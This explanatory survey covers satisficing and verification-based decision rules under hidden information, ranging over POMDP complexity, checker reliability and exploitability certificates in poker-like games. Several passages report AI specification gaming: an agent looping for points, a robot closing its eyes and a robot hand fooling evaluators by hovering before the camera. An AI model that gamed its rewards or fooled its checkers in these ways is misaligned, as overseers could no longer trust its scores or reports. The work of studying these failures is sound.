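# Settling for verified-good actions instead of optimal ones under hidden information

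## What does it mean to settle for a verified-good action?

Some agents are designed to settle for a verified-good action, which is one that a check has shown to be good enough by a standard fixed in advance. If no action passes the check, the agent does something safe or familiar. Whatever does the checking, such as a program, a statistical test or a person, is called the checker. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should instead take the action with the highest value, and most methods for training artificial agents also aim for this.

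These designs are most interesting when facts relevant to the choice are hidden, as when a poker player cannot see the other hands or a doctor choosing a dose cannot see how the patient's body will respond. They also matter to AI safety researchers, because an agent that maximizes a score tends to find ways of raising it that nobody wanted. An agent that settles for a good enough action might find fewer of them, though that depends a good deal on what the checker can observe.

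### Satisficing

The idea of stopping at good enough goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to "economic man", the textbook figure who knows the options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. He saw no evidence that people can or do perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. In his own model, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In his example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and sells when an offer beats it.

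A seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare them all and pick the largest. This was one of Simon's replies to the objection that a rational seller should hold out for $25,000 because it is better than $16,000.

Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a decision maker who sets an aspiration level for how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. The aspiration level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

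Too little computation or too little information can put the best option out of reach. In chess, the limit is computation. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched only for a move that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions. Information was the limit in Milwaukee, where Simon studied the playgrounds in the 1930s. Two agencies there kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook economic solution was to balance the marginal returns of the two, but Simon found that the agencies couldn't do this because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced.

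Whether satisficing is better than optimizing depends on the situation, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) found in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research. Optimizing sets the standard when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and satisficing typically falls short of it. But satisficing can do better than more elaborate methods when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or the problem is too large to solve. In those cases, a maximizer finds the optimum of a simplified model rather than of the real problem.

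### Scores that stand in for goals

Simon observed that when people cannot measure what they want, they replace it with a subgoal they can measure. Designers of AI systems do this all the time. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy is the score or reward that stands in for it. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective.

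The usual example is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It was trained on the video game CoastRunners, in which players are meant to finish a race but earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

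*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can tell apart. Suppose a robot's owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. This worst-case result shows that a bad switch exists, but not whether a given agent will make it.

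Language models do make such moves, but their rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited the scoring. The rate was zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Hidden states, beliefs and regret

Under partial observability, an agent, or whoever evaluates it, sees signals of the state of the world but not the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard treatment in AI. The agent can hold a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed so far. The agent then has to base its policy on this belief or on the history of observations.

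Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. It is a demanding standard under partial observability, because hindsight may include facts that the agent could not have known.

Hidden information also allows specification gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers cannot measure cleanliness directly, so they reward it for seeing no mess. The robot can earn that reward by closing its eyes. The paper points out that limiting the reward would not help, because the robot can do this without getting an unusually high score. A threshold would not help either, because a robot with its eyes closed fully meets the standard of "no visible mess".

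### The rule

These designs share a decision rule. Let V(a, s) be the value of action a when the hidden state is s, and let τ be the threshold. For each candidate action, the checker computes a lower bound L(a), which V(a, s) will not fall below if the stated assumptions hold. The agent accepts an action if L(a) ≥ τ. If no candidate qualifies, it takes a fallback action.

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel and cannot see whether a bridge is sound. Crossing is worth 10 if it is and −50 if it is not. Taking the road is worth 3 either way. The courier believes the bridge is sound with probability 90%, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and a courier who maximizes expected value would cross.

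If the courier requires a value of at least 2 in every hidden state, crossing fails because its lower bound is −50, and the road passes with 3. Following this rule gives up an average of one point a trip if the courier's belief is right. But if the true chance of soundness is 80%, crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average. A maximizer who overestim that chance would still cross, while the rule selects the road whatever the estimate. Crossing beats the road only when the chance of soundness is above about 88%, so an overestimate of two or three percentage points is enough to make the maximizer choose the worse option.

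Regret measures the reward lost through this caution. If the bridge stays sound for ten trips, a courier who always takes the road earns 30 instead of a possible 100, so the regret is 70. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls below the threshold, so here it is zero.

Four kinds of agent are easy to confuse. A maximizer takes the action with the highest estimated value. A plain satisficer takes the first action it finds whose estimated value meets a threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by estimated value. An agent that requires verification takes an action only if a check has shown that it meets the threshold, and otherwise uses a fallback.

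People tend to have the plain satisficer in mind when they think of settling. With a threshold of 2, a plain satisficer that considers the bridge first will cross it, because it estimates the value of crossing at 4. A modest threshold therefore doesn't protect against a wrong estimate.

### How much "verified" promises

The rule's result depends on what kind of lower bound L(a) is. Three common standards lead to different decisions about the bridge, even with the same belief (90%) and threshold (2).

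| Standard | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Good in every possible hidden state | Fails: −50 if unsound | Passes: 3 |
| Good with probability at least 95% | Fails: good with probability 90% | Passes: 3 |
| Good in expectation | Passes: worth 4 on average | Passes: 3 |

The strictest standard is to look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which is one of the procedures in Simon's 1955 paper. It needs no probabilities, so mistaken beliefs about how likely each state is cannot affect it. It does need a complete list of the possible states. If the road can flood and nobody thought of floods, the checker will pass a bad action, an error called a false accept.

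Requiring a high probability of success is less strict, but it doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. The bridge passes if the required probability is lowered from 95% to 90%, and it would still pass at 90% if a collapse meant losing 5,000 instead of 50.

An expected value takes the size of the loss into account, but it depends most heavily on the belief. It also does little to distinguish the agent from a maximizer. Both routes in the table pass, so an agent that then picks the passing action with the highest estimate will cross the bridge, as the maximizer did.

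Recent designs for AI agents combine these standards. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent proceeds only if the expected loss is within a limit and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if the probability of a loss above that limit is small. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) combines the "every state" standard with the "high probability" one. In its example, an agent plans to delete a directory because an old memory marks it as disposable, but someone may since have put shared results there. The agent keeps a set of possible worlds, built so that the true one is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and it may delete the directory only if deletion is safe in every world in the set. The probability of an unsafe deletion is therefore at most α, because one can happen only if the true world is missing from the set.

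Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that the rule's safety depends on the list of candidate worlds from which the set is drawn, which somebody or something has to propose. If the list omits the true world with probability β, the chance of an unsafe action can be as high as α + β. In their main simulation, with α at 5%, agents that acted on the single most plausible world did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for agents that followed the rule. But the simulator always put the true world on the list, so β was zero. It will not be zero for an agent working in a real file system, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it there.

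### When nothing passes

If the courier's threshold rises to 5, no action satisfies the rule. The road's payoff is only 3. The bridge fails whether the test is its worst-case payoff (−50), its expected payoff (4) or a 95% probability of reaching the threshold.

Simon recognized that a satisfactory action may not exist, and suggested either lowering the aspiration level or widening the search to options not yet considered. An AI agent can also refuse, wait, ask a person, or look for more information. Suppose that cracks show on half of unsound bridges and on a tenth of sound ones, and the courier looks and sees none. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the bridge is sound rises from 90% to about 94%. The expected value of crossing is now about 6.5, which is above a threshold of 5. Crossing still falls short in the worst case, and looking from the bank can't change that because half of unsound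 bridges show no cracks.

How much an agent loses by falling back depends heavily on whether it can gather information first. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, agents using a version of the rule that didn't let them do so fell back in 52.8% of episodes and completed only 44.7% of the tasks. When allowed up to two simple checks, such as reading a file's metadata, agents completed 97.4% and never fell back, with almost the same rate of unsafe actions. The fallback usually goes unchecked because designers tend to assume that waiting, or carrying on as before, is harmless, but it may not be for a courier carrying vaccines.

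### Proof, test and judgment

A proof establishes that an action meets the threshold in every case the assumptions allow. In chess, for example, a player proves a forced mate by finding a win against every reply the opponent could make, so the player doesn't need to know what the opponent intends. The weakness of a proof is that the model it starts from may leave out something real.

A statistical test works from a sample. Suppose 90 of 100 comparable bridges were sound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the truth, gives a lower limit of about 78% on the chance that a bridge is sound, at 95% confidence. At 78%, crossing is worth about −3, so the bridge fails a threshold of 2, though it would have passed at the plain estimate of 90%. At the same success rate, the courier would need records of about 1,350 bridges for the lower limit to pass.

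*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) built learning algorithms on tests of this sort. One algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It kept the existing treatment unless a test showed, with high confidence, that a change would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials, it never adopted a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. A conventional algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The confidence applies to an average over days, so a particular day can still go badly. The method also guards only against harms that the user has defined, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledged.

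For most tasks, nobody can write the proof or collect the sample, so a person or another model has to judge the action. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to grasp an object from people's judgments of whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. They knew what a grasp was, but they could see the hand from only one camera angle.

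## Is checking an action easier than finding the best one?

Settling for a verified-good action saves work only if checking a proposal takes less work than finding the best one. The verification-generation gap is the difference in difficulty between checking a proposed solution and producing one, and for many problems it is enormous. Suppose the courier has to visit 20 villages and be home within 300 kilometres. The courier can check a proposed route by adding up 21 distances, but may have to search through about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders to find one that is short enough.

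Computer scientists describe such problems with two classes, P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as a route. Every question in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that NP also contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. The courier's question is NP-complete, which means that a quick method for answering it would give a quick method for every question in NP. So if P and NP differ, no algorithm can find routes quickly on every map, although a computer can still check a given route quickly.

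The check is easy because it only tests whether the route is short enough. Confirming that a route is the shortest means ruling out every other order, and nobody knows a quick way to do that for every map. An agent that accepts any action with L(a) ≥ τ doesn't need to rule out the other actions.

### The cost of trial and error

Anyone who can check solutions can also generate them, though perhaps very slowly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing candidates at random and checking each one until one passes. If S is the set of possible answers and A the set of correct ones, this takes |S|/|A| checks on average, so the gap between generating a solution and checking one is the work of searching.

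The threshold affects the number of attempts needed by changing the size of A. If the courier will take any route among the shortest 1%, drawing routes at random takes 100 attempts on average, whether there are 20 villages or 200. If only the shortest will do, it takes around 10¹⁸ for 20 villages. A skilled proposer needs far fewer attempts. Repeated attempts also give an imperfect checker more chances to pass a bad action.

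The gap can also run the other way. When a question has exactly one correct answer, a generator can double as a checker, because it can produce the answer and compare. Generating is then at least as hard as checking. With many correct answers this argument fails, and Chandak and colleagues give an example from graph theory. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. It is trivial to produce two graphs that are not isomorphic: draw one with three lines and one with four. To verify that an arbitrary pair is not isomorphic, a checker has to exclude every relabelling, and for graphs of 20 points there are again about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Better methods than trying them all exist, but none is known to be quick for every pair. (Chandak and colleagues call this check NP-hard, which nobody has proved.)

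This reversal matters less for verified-good designs than it might seem, because their checker doesn't have to classify every pair correctly. It could count the lines, accept a pair if the counts differ and reject everything else. It would refuse many good pairs, but a proposer who knows the test can easily produce one that passes.

### Checking a policy when the state is hidden

An agent that acts over many steps has to choose a whole policy. When the agent can't observe the full state, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies the hidden states, actions, observations and rewards, along with the probabilities that connect them.

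Suppose the courier's van is either sound or faulty, and the courier cannot tell which. On days when the van is faulty, a warning light comes on with probability 80%. It never comes on when the van is sound. The courier's policy is to drive if the light is off and have the van repaired if it is on. Driving a sound van earns 10, but leaves it faulty the next day with probability 10%. Driving a faulty van loses 20 and leaves it faulty. A repair costs 5 and the van is sound the next day. Each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The value of the policy then satisfies two equations, one for each hidden state:

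V(sound) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(sound) + 0.1 V(faulty)]

V(faulty) = 0.8 × [−5 + 0.9 V(sound)] + 0.2 × [−20 + 0.9 V(faulty)]

The solution gives the policy a value of about 82 if the van starts out sound and 62 if it starts out faulty. With a 90% probability that the van starts out sound, the policy's expected value is about 80, so it passes a threshold of 75. The checker can establish this without knowing whether the van is sound.

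The same method works for any policy with a fixed, finite memory (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012, *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*). It uses one linear equation for each combination of hidden state and memory state. With 1,000 hidden states and 10 memory states, that makes 10,000 equations, which an ordinary computer can solve.

Deciding whether *any* policy reaches the threshold v is much harder. The difficulty depends on what the policy may remember and whether it may randomize.

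| Kind of policy | Is this one worth at least v? | Is any of them worth at least v? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action blindly | Linear equations | Easy: try each action |
| Repeats one random mix of actions blindly | Linear equations | NP-hard |
| Reacts to the latest observation only, without randomizing | Linear equations | NP-complete |
| Has a fixed amount of memory, without randomizing | Linear equations | NP-complete |
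| May use the whole history, finite number of steps | Can be hard | PSPACE-complete |
| May use the whole history, endless discounted steps | Can be hard | Undecidable |

Vlassis and colleagues proved that finding the best blind random mix of actions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Letting the agent mix its actions barely changes the work of checking a choice, but it turns the search for the best choice from trivial to intractable.

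Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP. The result applies when the policy may depend on everything the agent has observed and the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem. If the agent can see the state, the same problem is in P.

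The proof shows how hidden information makes the problem hard. It turns a logic puzzle into a POMDP. The puzzle has a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, which the agent and chance take turns setting. At the start of the POMDP, chance secretly selects one condition, and the agent gets a reward if that condition holds at the end. The task would be easy if the agent could see which condition was selected. Because it can't, it needs a strategy that satisfies every condition, whatever chance does.

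Better sensors don't necessarily make the problem easier. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, proved that the finite problem stays NP-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent may still finish the task without ever seeing the state, so its policy has to cover that case.

With endless steps, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every POMDP. When rewards are discounted, however, a planner that looks further and further ahead will eventually find out whether the best value is above or below the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal. This works because distant rewards have little effect on the total. In the van example, everything after day 100 changes it by less than a hundredth of a point. Without discounting, even approximating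 the best chance of success is undecidable.

Because all of these results are about reaching a threshold, an agent that gives up on the best policy and looks for one worth at least v can still face an intractable problem. The results describe the worst case, and a low threshold may be easy to meet in practice, but a designer can't assume so. Checking a simple policy that someone has already found, by contrast, is reliably easy.

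### Why "is it the best?" stays hard

When the agent can see the state, we can quickly test whether a policy is optimal by checking that no change of action in any single state would improve it. This test fails when the state is hidden. Kaelbling (1996) points out in a survey that the probabilities of what follows an observation then depend on the policy the agent is carrying out. In the van example, a courier who ignores the warning light drives a faulty van more often, so the van is more likely to be faulty even when the light is off. Changing the response to one observation changes what other observations indicate, so a policy that no single change improves can still be far from optimal.

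A designer can make the check easy by allowing only simple policies, but there may be no good ones among them. In Kaelbling's example of an agent looking for a printer, every deterministic policy that uses only the current observation takes infinitely many steps on average to get there. The checker would correctly reject all of them, leaving the agent with its fallback action.

### Two conditions on the easy check

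The linear equations work because the policy has few memory states. But a policy with a short description, such as a computer program, can respond differently to every history. With two possible observations a day, there are more than a billion histories after 30 days. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the expected reward of a compactly described policy over a finite number of steps is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A checker can still estimate the value by simulation. If total rewards lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower confidence limit about 1.2 points below the average of 10,000 simulated runs. This is usually precise enough unless the policy's value is very close to the threshold.

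Both the equations and the simulation need a correct model, which is a much more serious restriction. If the warning light comes on for only 40% of faulty days instead of 80%, the courier's policy is worth about 56 instead of 80. A checker that still assumed 80% would pass the policy at a threshold of 75, even if it calculated everything correctly.

One remedy is to list several possible models and require the policy to do well in all of them. Checking still takes little computation, since the checker solves the equations once per model. Here it would get 80 and 56, and reject the policy. Finding a policy, however, can get much harder. Bovy and colleagues studied problems in which the agent receives a distinct label for each state but doesn't know which of several labellings is in force. The problem is in P with one labelling but PSPACE-hard with several. The list of models also has to include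 the true one, a weakness it shares with Akewar and Ranjan's list of possible worlds.

### Mathematics: steps and proofs

When a language model chooses an action, the checker is often the same model or another one. The checker has no equations to solve, so researchers need to measure how much easier checking is than finding the best action.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept 200 solutions and had human experts label all 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if it was properly justified and did not rest on an earlier mistake. The labelling took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though the experts had the official answers. Gemini needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution, so it took people longer to check a machine's solution than it took the machine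 to write one.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a coin toss gets 50%. GPT-5 did best on single steps, with 86.5%. GPT-4.1 got 56.2%, and its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Weak checkers generally failed by accepting nearly everything, which is the worst way to fail in a design that relies on its checker.

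Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it judged accurately when checking its own solutions. The second was nearly always higher, which they take as grounds for some optimism that checking is easier than solving. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because a model that marked every step as correct would score the same on both measures.

Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence of a gap. It wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, yet it scored 78% at telling correct solutions from flawed ones across the whole set. But its scores imply that it accepted about 41% of the flawed solutions. The open model gpt-oss-120B was much better at checking when it reasoned for longer, while taking a majority vote over many quick judgments barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

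Pandit and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a grand example of an answer that is hard to verify. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof, found with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and would take more than six months to read at a line a second without stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Such a check leaves people little to verify beyond whether the short formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Few tasks outside mathematics have goals that can be stated so exactly.

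### Facts and stories

Recalling a fact involves no long search of this kind, but it is still harder than recognizing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer before they lost the ability to recognize it.

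The gap also appears in larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues asked it to check a proposed score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guesses are right half the time on yes-or-no questions and almost never on open ones. A check that accepts 12% of wrong answers is also far too unreliable to guard anything important.

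The models had particular trouble rejecting outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. An agent that checks its plans against what it remembers could easily approve an action that used to be safe but no longer is.

The apparent size of the gap also depends on what counts as checking. Chandak and colleagues showed models each option of a multiple-choice question separately, and gave credit only if a model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. On this strict measure, checking was about as hard as answering without options. Picking the right option from the full list was much easier, partly because wrong options tend to look wrong even without the question. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, a small model trained to choose without seeing the question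 was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Some tasks, such as writing stories, have no exact answer to check against. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best of their own by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the chosen stories to single drafts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was greater for the larger model. Since the judge was also a language model, some of this advantage could reflect similar preferences in the two models. But when Motwani and colleagues trained a model on its own comparisons, human annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

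### A cheap check of the wrong thing

The verification-generation gap applies to the checker's criterion, which may be only a proxy for the real goal. Suppose the courier's employer awards the 10 points for each day's parcels scanned as delivered. A courier who scans them at the depot and never drives gets 10 points every day, for a total of 100 with the same discount. This policy passes the threshold of 75 and beats the honest policy's 80. The checker can quickly and correctly confirm that it passes, even though no parcels are delivered.

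Motwani and colleagues observed something similar when they trained models for 200 steps, rewarding them on a single criterion of good writing, such as plot coherence. The overall quality of the stories rose for about 100 steps and then fell, while the score on the criterion kept rising. Anyone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

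## How can a strategy be certified in a game with hidden information?

An opponent in a card game can adapt to a player's strategy, whereas the chance that the courier's van breaks down doesn't depend on the courier's plans. If a player bets only with strong hands, a good opponent will notice and fold. To certify a strategy for such a game, a checker has to work out how badly the strategy could do against any opponent, including one who knows it and wants to beat it.

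### Trees, strategies and exploitability

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. At each branching point, or node, either a player chooses an action or a chance event occurs, such as the deal of a card. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) draws rock-paper-scissors as a tree in which one player moves first but conceals the choice. The other player's three nodes, one for each possible choice, form a single information set.

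In games, policies are usually called strategies. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set, and it is mixed if some choices are random. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, every equilibrium has the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy has at least this expected payoff against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its expected payoff falls below the value when the opponent responds as well as possible.

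A limit on exploitability fits the rule L(a) ≥ τ, where L is the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent that does best against it, and τ is the value of the game minus the loss the designer will tolerate. The guarantee holds against every opponent, but only on average over the cards, so a player with a perfect strategy can still lose any particular hand.

### Why nobody can judge an action on its own

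*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails, and only one player, the holder, sees it. The holder can either sell the coin or play. Selling earns the holder $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the holder plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. A right guess costs the holder $1, and a wrong one earns the holder $1. The guesser loses whatever the holder gains.

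If the guesser always picks heads, the holder can sell after heads and play after tails, for an average of $0.75. If the guesser always picks tails, the holder can average $0.25. But if the guesser picks heads 25% of the time, playing earns the holder $0.50 after heads and −$0.50 after tails, the same as selling, so the holder averages zero at best. The holder can also secure zero by always selling, so the value of the game is zero. The three ways of guessing therefore have exploitabilities of $0.75, $0.25 and zero.

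So heads is neither a good nor a bad guess in itself. Guessing heads 25% of the time is fine, but always guessing heads is terrible. The right mixture also depends on the selling prices, which belong to a part of the game tree where the guesser never moves. If those prices swap, so that tails is the lucky side, the guesser should pick heads 75% of the time, even though nothing that can happen after the holder plays has changed.

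Knowing what each action is worth isn't enough to certify a strategy either. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) has an example based on rock-paper-scissors in which rounds with scissors count double. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every action is worth zero on average, so every strategy is too, including always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock will lose every round to anyone who notices. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) gives this as the reason the search method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, is unsound when information is hidden. AlphaZero's search relies on each position having a single value, but when information is hidden, the value of an action can depend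 on how often the player chooses it.

The checker therefore has to examine a whole strategy.

### When the checker can search the whole tree

Once a strategy is fixed, finding the opponent's best response is a one-player problem that a computer can solve by working through the game tree. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025) released programs that compute exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets in under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

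Researchers had often compared strategies by playing them against each other instead, which can be misleading. Rock beats scissors, but that doesn't make rock a good strategy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes tests against a fixed set of opponents, because an agent can score well by exploiting their particular flaws while remaining easy to beat. Using the proper measure over 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that methods designed specially for these games did no better than general-purpose learning algorithms, which many researchers had expected to fail.

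An agent can also run this check on itself while it plays. An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it wins less than it could from a weak opponent. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built an agent that tracks how often the opponent takes each action, models the apparent mistakes, and proposes a strategy to exploit them. It computes the proposal's exact exploitability before playing it. If the exploitability is over budget, the agent tries a more cautious proposal, with the equilibrium strategy as its fallback.

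Li and Huang tested the agent mainly on Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with one private card per player and one shared card. The exploitability budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Finding a proposal took 6.6 seconds, more than 2,000 times as long as the 3 milliseconds needed to check it. Against 24 flawed opponents, the agent won 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would have. With perfect knowledge of the opponents, it could have won 1.17. A simpler agent with the same model of the opponent but no check played the best response to that model half the time. It won about as much, but at one point its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, nearly 14 times the budget.

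Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that set traps, for instance by playing badly until the agent began to exploit them and then exploiting it in return. Across three games and 36,000 hands, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the limit set by its certificate, apart from small numerical error. The check doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings without affecting the safety guarantee. However, the check requires the whole game tree.

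### A certificate from part of the tree

The poker people play has a much larger tree. According to Brown and Sandholm, two-player Texas hold'em has about 10¹³ decision points when bet sizes are fixed, and researchers have essentially solved that version. When bet sizes can vary, it has about 10¹⁶¹, more than any computer will ever search. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed how to bound exploitability after exploring only part of a tree.

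Their method works as follows:

1. Replace every unexplored branch with a leaf that has a lower and an upper bound on what the first player could earn there. The result is a pseudogame.
2. Solve it twice. In the pessimistic game each of these leaves pays the first player its lower bound, and in the optimistic game its upper bound.
3. Take the first player's strategy from the pessimistic game and the second player's from the optimistic one, so that each player is prepared for the worst.
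4. Compare the values of the two games. If they are close enough, stop. If not, explore the leaves that the players would reach if each hoped for the best, with the first player following the optimistic game and the second the pessimistic one. Then go back to step 2.

Let α\* be the value of the pessimistic game, β\* the value of the optimistic game, and u\* the unknown value of the real one. The first player's strategy guarantees at least α\*, whatever the opponent does and whatever the unexplored branches contain, so its exploitability is at most u\* − α\*. The second player's strategy limits the first player to at most β\*, so its exploitability is at most β\* − u\*. Adding the two bounds cancels u\*, so the total exploitability is at most β\* − α\*.

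Suppose the holder in Coin Toss has a third option, auctioning the coin. The bidding can last many rounds, and nobody has worked through them. We know from the rules only that an auction earns the holder between −$1 and $0.80 after heads, and between −$1 and −$0.60 after tails.

In the pessimistic game, an auction always loses $1, so the holder never uses it. The game's value is still zero, which the holder can guarantee by always selling. In the optimistic game, the holder auctions the coin after heads for $0.80 and sells it after tails for −$0.50, which averages $0.15. The guesser can prevent the holder from averaging more than that by guessing heads 25% of the time. So "always sell" and "guess heads 25% of the time" have a total exploitability of at most $0.15.

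When both players play optimistically, they reach only one unexplored leaf, the auction after heads. Suppose exploring the auction's first step shows that no bidder can pay more than $0.40. Selling after heads is then better than holding an auction, even in the optimistic game, and that game's value falls to zero.

| Auction after heads | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Total exploitability at most |
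|---|---|---|---|
| Between −$1 and $0.80 | $0 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Between −$1 and $0.40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both strategies are now exactly optimal. Proving this required examining only one step of one auction, and no part of the auction after tails.

The certificate consists of the explored part of the tree and the two strategies. It can be checked without solving any games. For each player, the checker finds the best response to the other's strategy, assuming that the deviating player gets the highest payoff the bounds allow at every unexplored leaf. This takes time proportional to the size of the explored part. The check is only reliable if the payoff bounds are correct. For example, if a rich collector could turn up at the auction after tails and pay $5, the certificate would be false but would still pass the check.

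### How small a certificate can be

If the players can see everything, a certificate can be tiny compared with the game. For example, a proof of a forced mate in chess needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's replies. Zhang and Sandholm point out that alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, exploits this. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only on the order of √N leaves in a regular tree with N leaves, alternating moves and no chance. In a game of 20 moves with two choices at each, that is about 2,000 leaves out of a million.

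A similar result nearly holds for hidden-information games in which each player makes a single concealed choice. In these games, a certificate of *approximate* equilibrium needs about √N leaves, times factors that depend on log N and the precision.

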